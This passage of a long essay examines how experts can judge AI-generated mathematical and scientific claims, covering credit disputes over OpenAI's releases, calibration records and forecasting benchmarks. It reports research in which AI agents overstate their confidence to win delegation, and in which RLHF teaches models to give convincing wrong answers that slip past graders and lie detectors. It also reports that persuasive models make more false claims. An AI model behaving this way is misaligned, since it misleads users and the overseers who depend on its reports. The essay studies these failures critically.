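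OpenAI announced that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade. It later changed the wording, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Miller accused the company of deliberately disregarding earlier work. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought its mathematicians had done their best to credit people, and instead blamed a "big PR machine" trying to sound impressive. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. It is easier to show that the announcement was inaccurate than that the company disregarded earlier work on purpose.

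Credit affects promotions, and it also affects how well experts can judge a claim. Citations help specialists see which steps are already familiar and where to look for the new one. Omitting them makes the proof slower to check and makes the model look more inventive than it was. A mathematician who omitted them would also have to face the uncredited colleagues as referees, whereas OpenAI had published the results itself.

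### Rules in place of a reputation

Mathematicians have tried to write down standards that reputation used to enforce. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, grew out of a conference of about 60 people, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Under its recommendations, responsibility for correctness and complete citations "remains exclusively with the human authors", and automated systems get no credit. It also recommends that authors disclose the tools they used and publish in peer-reviewed venues, using press releases and blog posts only to support those publications.

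This is in tension with OpenAI's position in August. Listing a human as the discoverer of an argument no human found is dishonest, but readers have nobody to trust unless a human answers for it. Papers could resolve this by separating discovery from vouching, which authorship has always combined, and stating when a mathematician vouches for a proof without having discovered it.

The declaration is not binding, and its working group concedes that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. In September OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the group's website, its nine unpaid members, who include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, have no power over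 any company's decisions.

AGMAI collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians before issuing its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on 29 September 2026. It recommends the traditional route of a preprint, a journal and talks for any paper that a responsible mathematician fully understands. For proofs that nobody yet understands, it recommends that the AI company search the literature, write readable papers, disclose how it got the results and help pay for people to understand them. It says existing nonprofit institutions, not the company, should decide who gets the money.

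OpenAI's October release came a week later. The table compares it with some of the group's requests, using details from International Business Times and ČT24.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | All results came from an unreleased model |
| Name the model | Not named |
| Publish the prompts | Not published, though some of the wording is known |
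| Summarise the model's reasoning | Done for ten results |
| Give the time and computing cost | Estimates given |
| Say how many comparable problems it failed to solve | About 4,000 attempted, but no list of failures |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | About 42 per cent of main results |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |

OpenAI followed several of the recommendations in part but ignored the one AGMAI put first, so Peter Woit of Columbia University was too harsh when he wrote in *Slopocalypse* that it had completely ignored them. AGMAI declined to grade the release and left that to the mathematical community. OpenAI could therefore say it had drawn on the advice of eminent people, while readers had no verdict from those people on whether it had followed that advice.

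In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Martin Hairer (2026) wrote that he expected AI companies to spin whatever the group said, with a publicity operation that "dwarfs anything we could possibly come up with". He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad releases if they refused to say what a good one would look like.

### Attention, belief and anger

Semmelweis had only a supporter's editorial to publicize his claims. According to Mint, OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in September used computing worth $22.5 million at the company's own prices. Newspapers around the world covered the release that followed in October.

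For the headline results, this almost rules out neglect. It also spreads belief in a result faster than anyone can check it. About a week after Alpöge's announcement, Meta's AI chief was writing that superintelligence was arriving and members of Congress were demanding curbs on AI, while Common Dreams still described the proof as unverified. The proof was right, but most of the people reacting couldn't know that, and a wrong proof from the same company might have had a similar reception for a few days.

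Among experts, a rich sponsor can have the opposite effect. By late September nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed an open letter on the misuse of AI in their subject, and OpenAI had withdrawn its sponsorship of an event at Caltech after researchers there objected. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) has 752 members, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, and they pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. AHM (2026) denied that the October release advanced mathematics at all. Its statement came out one day after the manuscripts, so it can't have been based on reading most of them.

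An expert who boycotts an AI company neglects its correct theorems, however good the reasons for the boycott, whereas Semmelweis's critics at least disputed his numbers. The 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard later in October, some of them from industry, instead called for lasting partnerships with AI companies, guided by mathematicians, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

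Competition between sponsors can also make false rejection more likely, because it leads to rushed, badly written papers. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, for example, who was working with Alpöge on problems related to Navier–Stokes, released their papers early in September. He apologised for one of them, which he said "can only be described as AI slop", and attributed the haste to outside pressure.

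### Whether the sponsor matters

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who paid for it, so an expert who rejects a theorem because of OpenAI's conduct has made an error of logic. An expert who has checked every step can ignore the sponsor. But most people who hear of a result haven't checked it, and they see only what the sponsor chose to publish.

Choosing which results to publish can greatly change the strength of the evidence. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises a 10 per cent chance that the effect is real to 64 per cent. If the company ran the experiment 20 times and published one success, the published experiment would look the same, but the chance of at least one false alarm with no real effect would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The likelihood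 ratio would fall to about 1.6, and the probability that the effect is real would be only 15 per cent.

The cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites fit this worry, since 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 38 per cent of those funded by nonprofits. If both groups tested equally good drugs, and the nonprofit studies were always right, the company studies would have missed about 33 of every 38 drugs that deserved an unfavourable conclusion. But companies may have paid for studies of drugs they already had reason to think would work. The two percentages fit either explanation, so a reader needs to know how the companies chose their studies.

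In mathematics, selective reporting can't make a checked proof wrong, but it does affect how far to trust unchecked proofs and what to expect of the model's next claim. Gary Marcus asked about the failures behind OpenAI's August results, and the programmer Simon Willison had already noticed their omission on the day of the announcement (Willison, 2026).

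## Calibration records in place of personal reputation

A long test record could partly replace a personal reputation when experts judge an AI system's claims. Experts can ask the system thousands of questions, have it state its confidence in each answer, and count how often it is right at each level of confidence. No lone scientist could build such a record, and Ramanujan's letter didn't say how sure he was of each formula.

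Gooen (2025) argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that AI systems that advise on strategy should earn trust through "consistent, verifiable performance" rather than authority or charisma. Such a record could also be fairer than reputation, because an unknown developer's system can answer the same questions as a famous company's and be scored by the same standard.

### Scoring stated confidence

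The usual measure of such a record is the Brier score. For each claim, let p be the probability the source gave it, and let y be 1 if the claim proved correct and 0 if it proved wrong. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all the claims, so lower is better and zero is perfect. For a claim given 80 per cent, (p − y)² is 0.04 if the claim is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong.

A source that wants a good Brier score should be honest. If the real chance that a claim is correct is q, the expected score for stating p is

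q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the source does best by stating exactly q. If it is 60 per cent sure and says 90 per cent, its expected score gets worse by 0.09.

The score also splits into three parts. Put claims with the same stated probability p into one group. Let f be the group's share of all claims, s the share of the group that is correct, and b the base rate. Then

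Brier score = sum of f(p − s)² − sum of f(s − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if the share of correct claims in each group matches the probability the source gave them, so that 80 per cent of the claims given 80 per cent are correct. The second sum is the resolution, which measures how well the source separates claims that are likely to be correct from those that are not. The last term is the uncertainty, which the source can't change because it depends only on the base rate.

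The table shows three sources that each judge the same 1,000 claims, of which 100 are correct.

| What the source states | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 50% for 180 claims (90 correct), 1.2% for the other 820 (10 correct) | 0 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.055 |
| 90% for the same 180 claims, 40% for the other 820 | 0.152 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.207 |

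The source that always says 10 per cent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which claims to examine. The badly overconfident source has the worst score, yet it sorts the claims as well as the best source does. An expert who has its record can learn to treat its 90 per cent as 50 per cent. Other people can correct a source's calibration this way, but they can't add resolution that its reports lack.

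### How well AI systems judge their own research

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested how well a model could predict which mathematical problems it would solve. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies differential equations to curved shapes. It gave a probability of settling each one, all at least 50 per cent. The same family of models then worked on the list until 1 September. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that were already solved or badly stated. The average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7 per cent, and the models solved nine (10.3 per cent).

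The model's Brier score was 0.351. It would have scored 0.25 by forecasting 50 per cent every time, and 0.093 by forecasting 10.3 per cent, the share of conjectures it solved. Grouping the forecasts into bands gives a calibration error of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. The forecasts still helped with choosing problems, since the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75 per cent chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. Letting the model pick the problems probably made its overconfidence worse, because a model that picks problems it rates as likely to be solved will tend to pick those whose difficulty it underestimates.

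The model made these forecasts before it began work, and its finished claims were much more reliable. It claimed no solution to 75 of the 87 problems. It answered 11 of the 92 that were still open when it made its forecasts. Nine of those answers were real solutions, and two exploited gaps in the wording of the question. A separate instance of the model had to approve each solution, so these results reflect the reliability of the whole process. They give some support to the more favourable reading of OpenAI's October success rate, in which the model reports failure on most problems and is usually right about the rest.

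AI agents have done worse at judging work they have just finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and had each review its own solutions. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73 per cent on average but succeeded on 35 per cent of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77 per cent, and its success rate was 22 per cent. Telling the models to look for bugs when reviewing reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

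For GPT-5.2-Codex, a statistical correction based on the actual results worked far better than the bug hunt, reducing the average gap between stated and actual success from 42 points to 1. But the model had given a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The corrected estimates were therefore close to giving the base rate every time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that agents' stated confidence can help to rank their answers but needs recalibrating before anyone reads it as a probability.

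### The best-tested records

AI systems have their best public records in forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks AI systems and professional forecasters for probabilities on the same questions about the future, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. As Metaculus (2026) points out, nobody knows the answers yet, so a model can't have learned them in training.

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*) and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In February, Metaculus had projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

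AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. On ForecastBench, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That comparison is less certain because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since.

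Even these records leave a lot of room for chance. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been the better one. The best individual professionals also did better than the team scores suggest, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose experts check 300 of a system's claims and find no errors. If its true error rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when e is about 1 per cent. The experts can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of claims checked gives approximately this upper limit, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 claims without an error.

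This calculation assumes that the claims are independent, and claims from one model are not. A single sign error made OpenAI withdraw three of its October manuscripts. If errors in any two claims have a correlation of 0.05, which sounds small, the number of independent claims that would carry the same weight is

300 ÷ (1 + 299 × 0.05) ≈ 19

With 19 independent claims and no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 15 per cent. More testing of the same kind hardly helps, because at this correlation even a million claims count as no more than 20 independent ones under the formula.

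The 15 per cent figure is rather pessimistic, since it comes from treating the record as about 19 blocks of claims, each entirely right or entirely wrong. The same correlation also arises if all 300 claims share one error rate that varies between rounds of testing. If that rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown rates, the limit on the average error rate is about 5.5 per cent. Either way, the record is much weaker evidence than the simple calculation suggests.

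The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure for scientific claims by current systems. Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that shared errors are common, even between models from different companies. When the three models predicted whether they would succeed before starting work, all three gave the same prediction for 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. A record drawn from many subjects and kinds of argument is therefore more useful than a longer one from a single subject.

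### Choosing the right comparison

Experts who use a record have to decide which past claims resemble the new one. Statisticians call that set the reference class, and the choice can matter more than the size of the record. Suppose a system has made 9,900 routine claims, of which 99 per cent were correct, and 100 surprising ones, of which 40 per cent were correct. Its overall accuracy is 98.4 per cent. An expert who applies that figure to the next surprising claim, instead of 40 per cent, will trust the claim far too much.

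Experts could judge a system by its surprising claims alone, but that record would be short. If a system has made five unprecedented claims and all were correct, its error rate on such claims could still be as high as 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Counting a broader class of claims lengthens the record but includes claims too different from the one being judged.

A model's confidence can be accurate on easy questions but badly wrong on hard ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions. The models were 88 per cent confident on average and right 79 per cent of the time. They were underconfident on easy school and science questions and overconfident on hard logic puzzles. In one test, models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess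 was within a given number of years. Their average confidence that a guess was within one year was 34.2 per cent, but the true chance was 9.6 per cent.

People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes too little with the difficulty of the question. If so, better models may reduce the problem, and there is some sign of this. Across the whole age test, the models designed for step-by-step reasoning averaged 53.5 per cent confidence and a score of 54.2 per cent, while the ordinary chat models were about 14 points overconfident. But a record on textbook questions would still be a poor guide to how far to trust a system that says it is 95 per cent confident in a new theory.

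Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran around late 2025. A conditional question asks, for example, how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Much of science consists of questions about what would happen if something else changed, so a good record of predicting news events may not carry over to science.

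Judges also have to consider who chose the questions. Imagine a cautious scientist who takes on 100 easy problems and gets 95 right. A better one takes on 20 easy problems and 80 hard ones, and gets all the easy ones and 48 of the hard ones right, for a total of 68. In *Track Records*, Huang mentions this as one reason a top scientist's record may look worse than it should. An AI system that attempts only what it can do will look better for the same reason. Metaculus avoids the problem by comparing forecasters on identical questions.

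### New versions and lucky ones

A system's record applies only to the version that produced it. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran many models with the same instructions and ranked GPT-5.1 above its successor, GPT-5.2, with average scores of 11.32 and 8.62. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the newer model may not really have been worse, but nobody could have assumed it would be better.

The software around the model also affects how well it forecasts. None of Metaculus's own bots, which ran leading models in a simple standard set-up, reached the top ten in the spring tournament. Outside developers took the best places, and the winning bot ran several research processes for each question and combined repeated forecasts. A developer who changes the search tools or instructions therefore changes the claimant, even if the model's name stays the same.

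Experts could give each new version the old questions, but the answers may have been in its training data. New questions avoid this problem, though many take months to resolve, and the developer may have replaced the version by then. In the meantime, experts can use the previous version's record as a rough starting point.

A developer can make weak evidence look strong by choosing which results or which system to publish. If a company makes 1,024 variants of a system and each one guesses randomly on ten yes-or-no questions, on average one variant will get all ten right. A human outsider can't create variants of himself and present only the best one to experts. Readers of a record therefore need to know how many systems and how many questions the developer tried.

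Luck can do harm even when everyone reports everything. In Huang's computer model, scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round and revises their opinion with some random error. They also move towards the opinions of the scientists whose predictions have been most accurate so far, and everyone's complete record is public.

The community ended up less accurate than one whose members ignored each other. Early on, some scientists had good records by luck, and their mistaken opinions spread. After that, opinions were so similar that the records could hardly show who was better. When the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting the records, accuracy improved greatly. Having half of them choose at random whom to consult also helped, but much less.

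All the scientists in Huang's model work on one simple problem, so the model can't show how often this happens in a real field. It does suggest a danger with AI, because one famous success can lead a whole field to consult the same system within weeks. If the system's opinions then shape the experts' opinions, their later agreement with it will look like confirmation.

### Successes that the expert never sees

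Experts seldom learn whether a claim they rejected was correct, and anyone who can overrule a machine has the same problem. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person who supervises a machine on repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor finds out whether the machine's advice was correct only by performing the biopsy.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* shows that such a person may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever settling whether it is better, or may become wrongly convinced that it is. Both outcomes can occur without prejudice against machines, because someone trying to make the best decision each time will collect a biased sample of the machine's work.

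In science, pursuing a claim tests it, as a biopsy tests a diagnosis. A laboratory that tests only the AI predictions it already finds plausible will have a record only of cases where the AI and the experts agreed. That record can't show who is right when they disagree, which is what the experts need to know if the system is superhuman. A published record from elsewhere would help if it included tests of predictions this laboratory would have ignored.

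### When a source gains from being relied on

So far the source has been honest about its confidence, even when it was wrong. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) considers an AI agent that profits whenever somebody relies on it. A user can do a task herself, which always works, or pay the agent to try for less than doing it herself would cost. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and tells her one or the other. If she delegates the task, the agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds. She doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest.

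If a finished task is worth r to her, doing it herself costs e and the fee is c, she should delegate when the chance of success is above

1 − (e − c) ÷ r

With r = 10, e = 5 and c = 2, this is 70 per cent. An honest report would tell her what she needs to know. But Arghal and colleagues prove that consistent honesty is not an equilibrium of their two-round game, because an agent that cares only about fees would gain by misreporting. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a confident report, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing.

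A good reputation can make an agent bluff more often. If its reputation would survive a failure, the agent always claims high confidence, even when it isn't confident. If it would lose the user's trust after a single failure, and it cares enough about the next fee, it bluffs only some of the time.

The user sees how a task turned out only if she delegates it to the agent. An agent that expects to fail can therefore report low confidence, lose the job and leave no failure on its record. If someone tested a sample of tasks regardless of the user's decisions, reporting low confidence would no longer reliably keep failures off the record. Many tests would also expose overstated confidence, which a user can mistake for bad luck when there are few results. If an agent assigns 90 per cent confidence to each of 100 independent claims and only 74 are correct, the result is more than five standard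 deviations below the expected 90.

Arghal and colleagues also gave a language model the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. In a second experiment, it answered real mathematics questions and had to estimate its own chances of being correct. The game's incentives doubled its overconfidence, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Of the answers it rated at least 90 per cent likely to be correct, 74.0 per cent were correct under these incentives, compared with 86.8 per cent when the researchers simply asked for its confidence.

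By their estimate, the model's behaviour in the first experiment would destroy 68 per cent of what a trusting user could gain from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent bluffed, 71 per cent of that loss would remain, because the agent's reports no longer distinguished good bets from bad ones. In terms of the Brier score, the agent had lost resolution as well as calibration.

The researchers supplied the incentive in these experiments, so the results don't show that AI systems in ordinary use bluff this often. But developers earn more when people rely on their systems, and a company that keeps whichever version its customers use most could unintentionally select for inflated confidence.

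### Records that are harder to game

Sealed predictions would stop a source from changing its claims after an experiment. Before the experiment starts, the developer records the system's prediction and its probability in a file and publishes a digital fingerprint of that file. Once the result is known, the developer releases the file, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. However, a developer could seal two opposite predictions and release only the one that came true, so the rules would have to require developers to announce how many predictions they have sealed and to release them all.

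Having someone else fix the problem set in advance guards against selective reporting, because every unanswered question counts. Metaculus sets questions this way for forecasting, and the First Proof challenge did so for mathematics in June 2026, when the best model scored 6 out of 10, as Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. Someone independent also has to decide what counts as a success. The model appeared to have solved 13 of 100 conjectures until Khaitan and colleagues audited their list and found that four of the 13 didn't count.

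Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a form of reliability tracking that, unlike these methods, does not need the developer's cooperation. Software would collect a person's or organisation's public statements, date a sample of them and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened and the promises against what the speaker did. Readers would see a separate rating for each kind of statement, and perhaps for each topic. Forethought estimates that assessing one track record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

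Forethought expects people to game the ratings by saying only boring things or by deleting statements that have aged badly, so it suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It proposes testing AI systems' calibration with scoring rules such as the Brier score, across many subjects and degrees of ambiguity. It doesn't resolve the problem that a language model doing the checking may share the mistakes of the model it is checking.

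For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust. That would not have helped Semmelweis, because most of his contemporaries would have chosen the authorities who disagreed with him. Iyengar (2026), in *Trust via Reputation of Conviction*, proposes a better rule for outsiders. A source earns credit when independent judges come to agree with it after considering its evidence, whatever they believed before. Even a fair record like this can come late for the most important claims. Wegener would have earned a great deal of credit under this rule, but only decades after his death.

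### What a record can justify

A good calibration record gives experts a starting probability for a system's next claim. Suppose a system is tested on new questions from many subjects, and 95 per cent of the claims it makes with 95 per cent confidence are correct. An expert can then reasonably start close to 95 per cent for another claim of the same kind. This is enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as which experiment to run next. It may also be enough for a mathematician who wants to use a routine lemma and would soon notice if it were false.

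Suppose the system confidently endorses 95 per cent of correct claims that would overturn a field and 5 per cent of wrong ones, so that its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 19. If experts had given such a claim a 0.1 per cent chance of being correct, they should now give it about 2 per cent. That is far too low for them to accept the claim, but it is nearly 20 times their earlier estimate, so they should examine the claim much sooner than they otherwise would.

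The experts' estimate of one chance in 1,000 may be wrong, because it is based on the view that the claim disputes. A system's record could be enough on its own to justify overruling them only if it included enough claims of the same kind. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system is right at least 90 per cent of the time when it contradicts a whole field, experts would need to see it make 29 such claims without a mistake, even if the claims were independent. Few fields have been overturned even two or three times in a century.

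## How training can make wrong claims convincing

Arghal and colleagues gave their AI agent an incentive to bluff. Ordinary training can unintentionally create a similar incentive, because developers train models partly on the approval of graders, who can approve only what looks right to them.

Human outsiders had little chance to learn which mistakes their judges would miss. Ramanujan wrote to a handful of mathematicians, and Wegener published four editions of one book. A language model makes an enormous number of graded attempts before any expert reads its first claim. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. The grader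 can also be another language model. Either way, if the grader misses a mistake, the wrong answer scores at least as high as an equally polished correct one.

### Picking the answer that graders like best

Suppose a model answers a hard question 100 times. Of these answers, 20 are correct, 70 contain a mistake that the grader notices, and 10 contain a mistake that the grader misses. A randomly chosen answer will probably be wrong, but the grader catches seven out of every eight wrong answers.

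If the model now answers eight times, we can keep an answer that the grader approves. The chance that the grader approves none of the eight is 0.7⁸, or about 6 per cent. A third of the approved answers are wrong, so 63 per cent of the time the final answer is correct, and 31 per cent of the time it has a mistake that the grader missed.

The selection has tripled the share of correct answers, which is why developers do it, but it has also removed most of the mistakes that the grader could see. The grader now misses 84 per cent of the wrong answers that remain, up from 12.5 per cent before selection. That figure is P(convincing | wrong), so the likelihood ratio of the grader's approval has fallen from 8 to about 1.2. An expert with the same blind spots as the grader would learn almost nothing from finding the chosen answer convincing.

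The result is worse if wrong answers look better to the grader than correct ones. This can happen because a correct proof has to work through the hard step, which a wrong proof can gloss over. The table shows the result when the grader rates answers whose mistakes it missed slightly above correct ones.

| Answers to choose from | Rating of missed mistakes | Correct | Mistake missed | Mistake caught |
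|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 8 | Same as correct answers | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 8 | Higher | 37% | 57% | 6% |
| 30 | Same as correct answers | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 30 | Higher | 4% | 96% | 0% |

With the biased grader, accuracy rises at first as selection gets stronger, then collapses. Harder questions also reduce accuracy, even with an unbiased grader. If only two of the 100 answers are correct and the grader misses the mistakes in ten others, five out of six approved answers are wrong, and producing more answers doesn't change that proportion.

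Training is more gradual than picking one answer out of eight, but it has a similar effect because it makes answers that resemble the approved ones more common.

### The first direct demonstration

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that a standard training method can make a model's wrong claims convincing even when nobody tells the model to deceive. In one of their two tasks, a model read a passage several thousand words long, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem.

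People then judged the results without knowing whether they came from before or after the training. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes for each answer. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

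Training the model barely improved its answers, but people approved more of them. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent on the reading task and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent on the programming task. On the reading task, people misjudged 58.5 per cent of the trained model's answers, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Even if they had accepted every correct answer on that task, they would have been only 1.5 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one, down from 2.4 times before training.

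After training, wrong answers were harder to catch, even though the judges put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after training, and they wrote slightly more tests for the later programs. Before training, the reading model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it invented plausible statistics and argued consistently. The programming model wrote more tangled code, which led the students to test programs instead of reading them. One wrong program passed every test that a student wrote for it but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's own tests.

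Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on this one. A lie detector for AI may therefore miss such errors, since training can favour misleading answers without the model representing them as lies.

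We can't infer much about current systems from the size of these effects. The models were tiny by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and people had only three minutes to check an argument against a long passage. The programming reward was also crude. To imitate how people check code, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A company with better tests should see a smaller effect. But training can have this effect whenever graders miss some kinds of error, and anyone grading a superhuman system will miss some.

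A later experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that a model could earn high approval while becoming less candid. After the model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of its responses the top rating. On the paper's Marketplace test, it also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

### Whether persuasive models are less accurate

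The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics, not science, but they measured accuracy as well as persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

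This is the selection procedure from the example above, used here to select for persuasiveness. In the open models that the researchers had trained for conversation, it moved people's opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The differences between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were larger. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

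The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims a model made, true or false, predicted how persuasive it was, and models that made more of them tended to get a larger share wrong. In the most persuasive set-ups, a model made about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, and 30 per cent were inaccurate. The average was under six claims, with 16 per cent inaccurate. A person talking to one of the most persuasive models therefore heard about seven false claims in a conversation, compared with an average of about one.

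Persuasiveness and accuracy tend to trade off, but not always. Another method, training models to imitate earlier successful conversations, made their claims more accurate without making them less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested newer models and found that some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

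The humans in that study included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and the models beat them too. On average, a model replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who had received coaching by then.

The listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. They were members of the public discussing policy, and a specialist reading about her own subject would surely do better. But a system that answers every objection with 20 more facts gives her a longer document to check, and in the simulation by Bańka and Chudziak, a checker who tested five statements passed most of the long documents that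 contained errors.

People can learn to discount a persuasive source that is often wrong, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed puzzles in physics, probability and logic with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistants 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable ones 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable assistants 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable ones 48 per cent, which was not a clear difference.

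The correct side of a question had an advantage only when the students were already confident in their answer. This is encouraging for experts judging claims in areas they know well. But they have little basis for confidence about a superhuman AI's claim, and may not learn the correct answer for years.

### Research mathematicians as judges

The First Proof challenge presented AI arguments to experts. On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten problems that they had solved but whose solutions they had not yet released. Most were lemmas, the smaller theorems that lead to a larger one. *First Proof* (2026) explains that these lemmas came from works whose main results were beyond the AI systems of the time. Anyone could try the problems for a week.

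Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the organisers had already tried the best public models. The models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, so the models' confidence did not help distinguish the correct proofs from the wrong ones. Several attempts by outsiders also looked credible at first, but experts quickly began to question them after the organisers released their own solutions on 14 February. Howlett called most of the submissions "very convincing nonsense".

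OpenAI posted ten proofs that day from an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) dropped the proof of the second problem from these six and kept the other five. All five still appeared correct in mid-March (Howlett, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, 2026).

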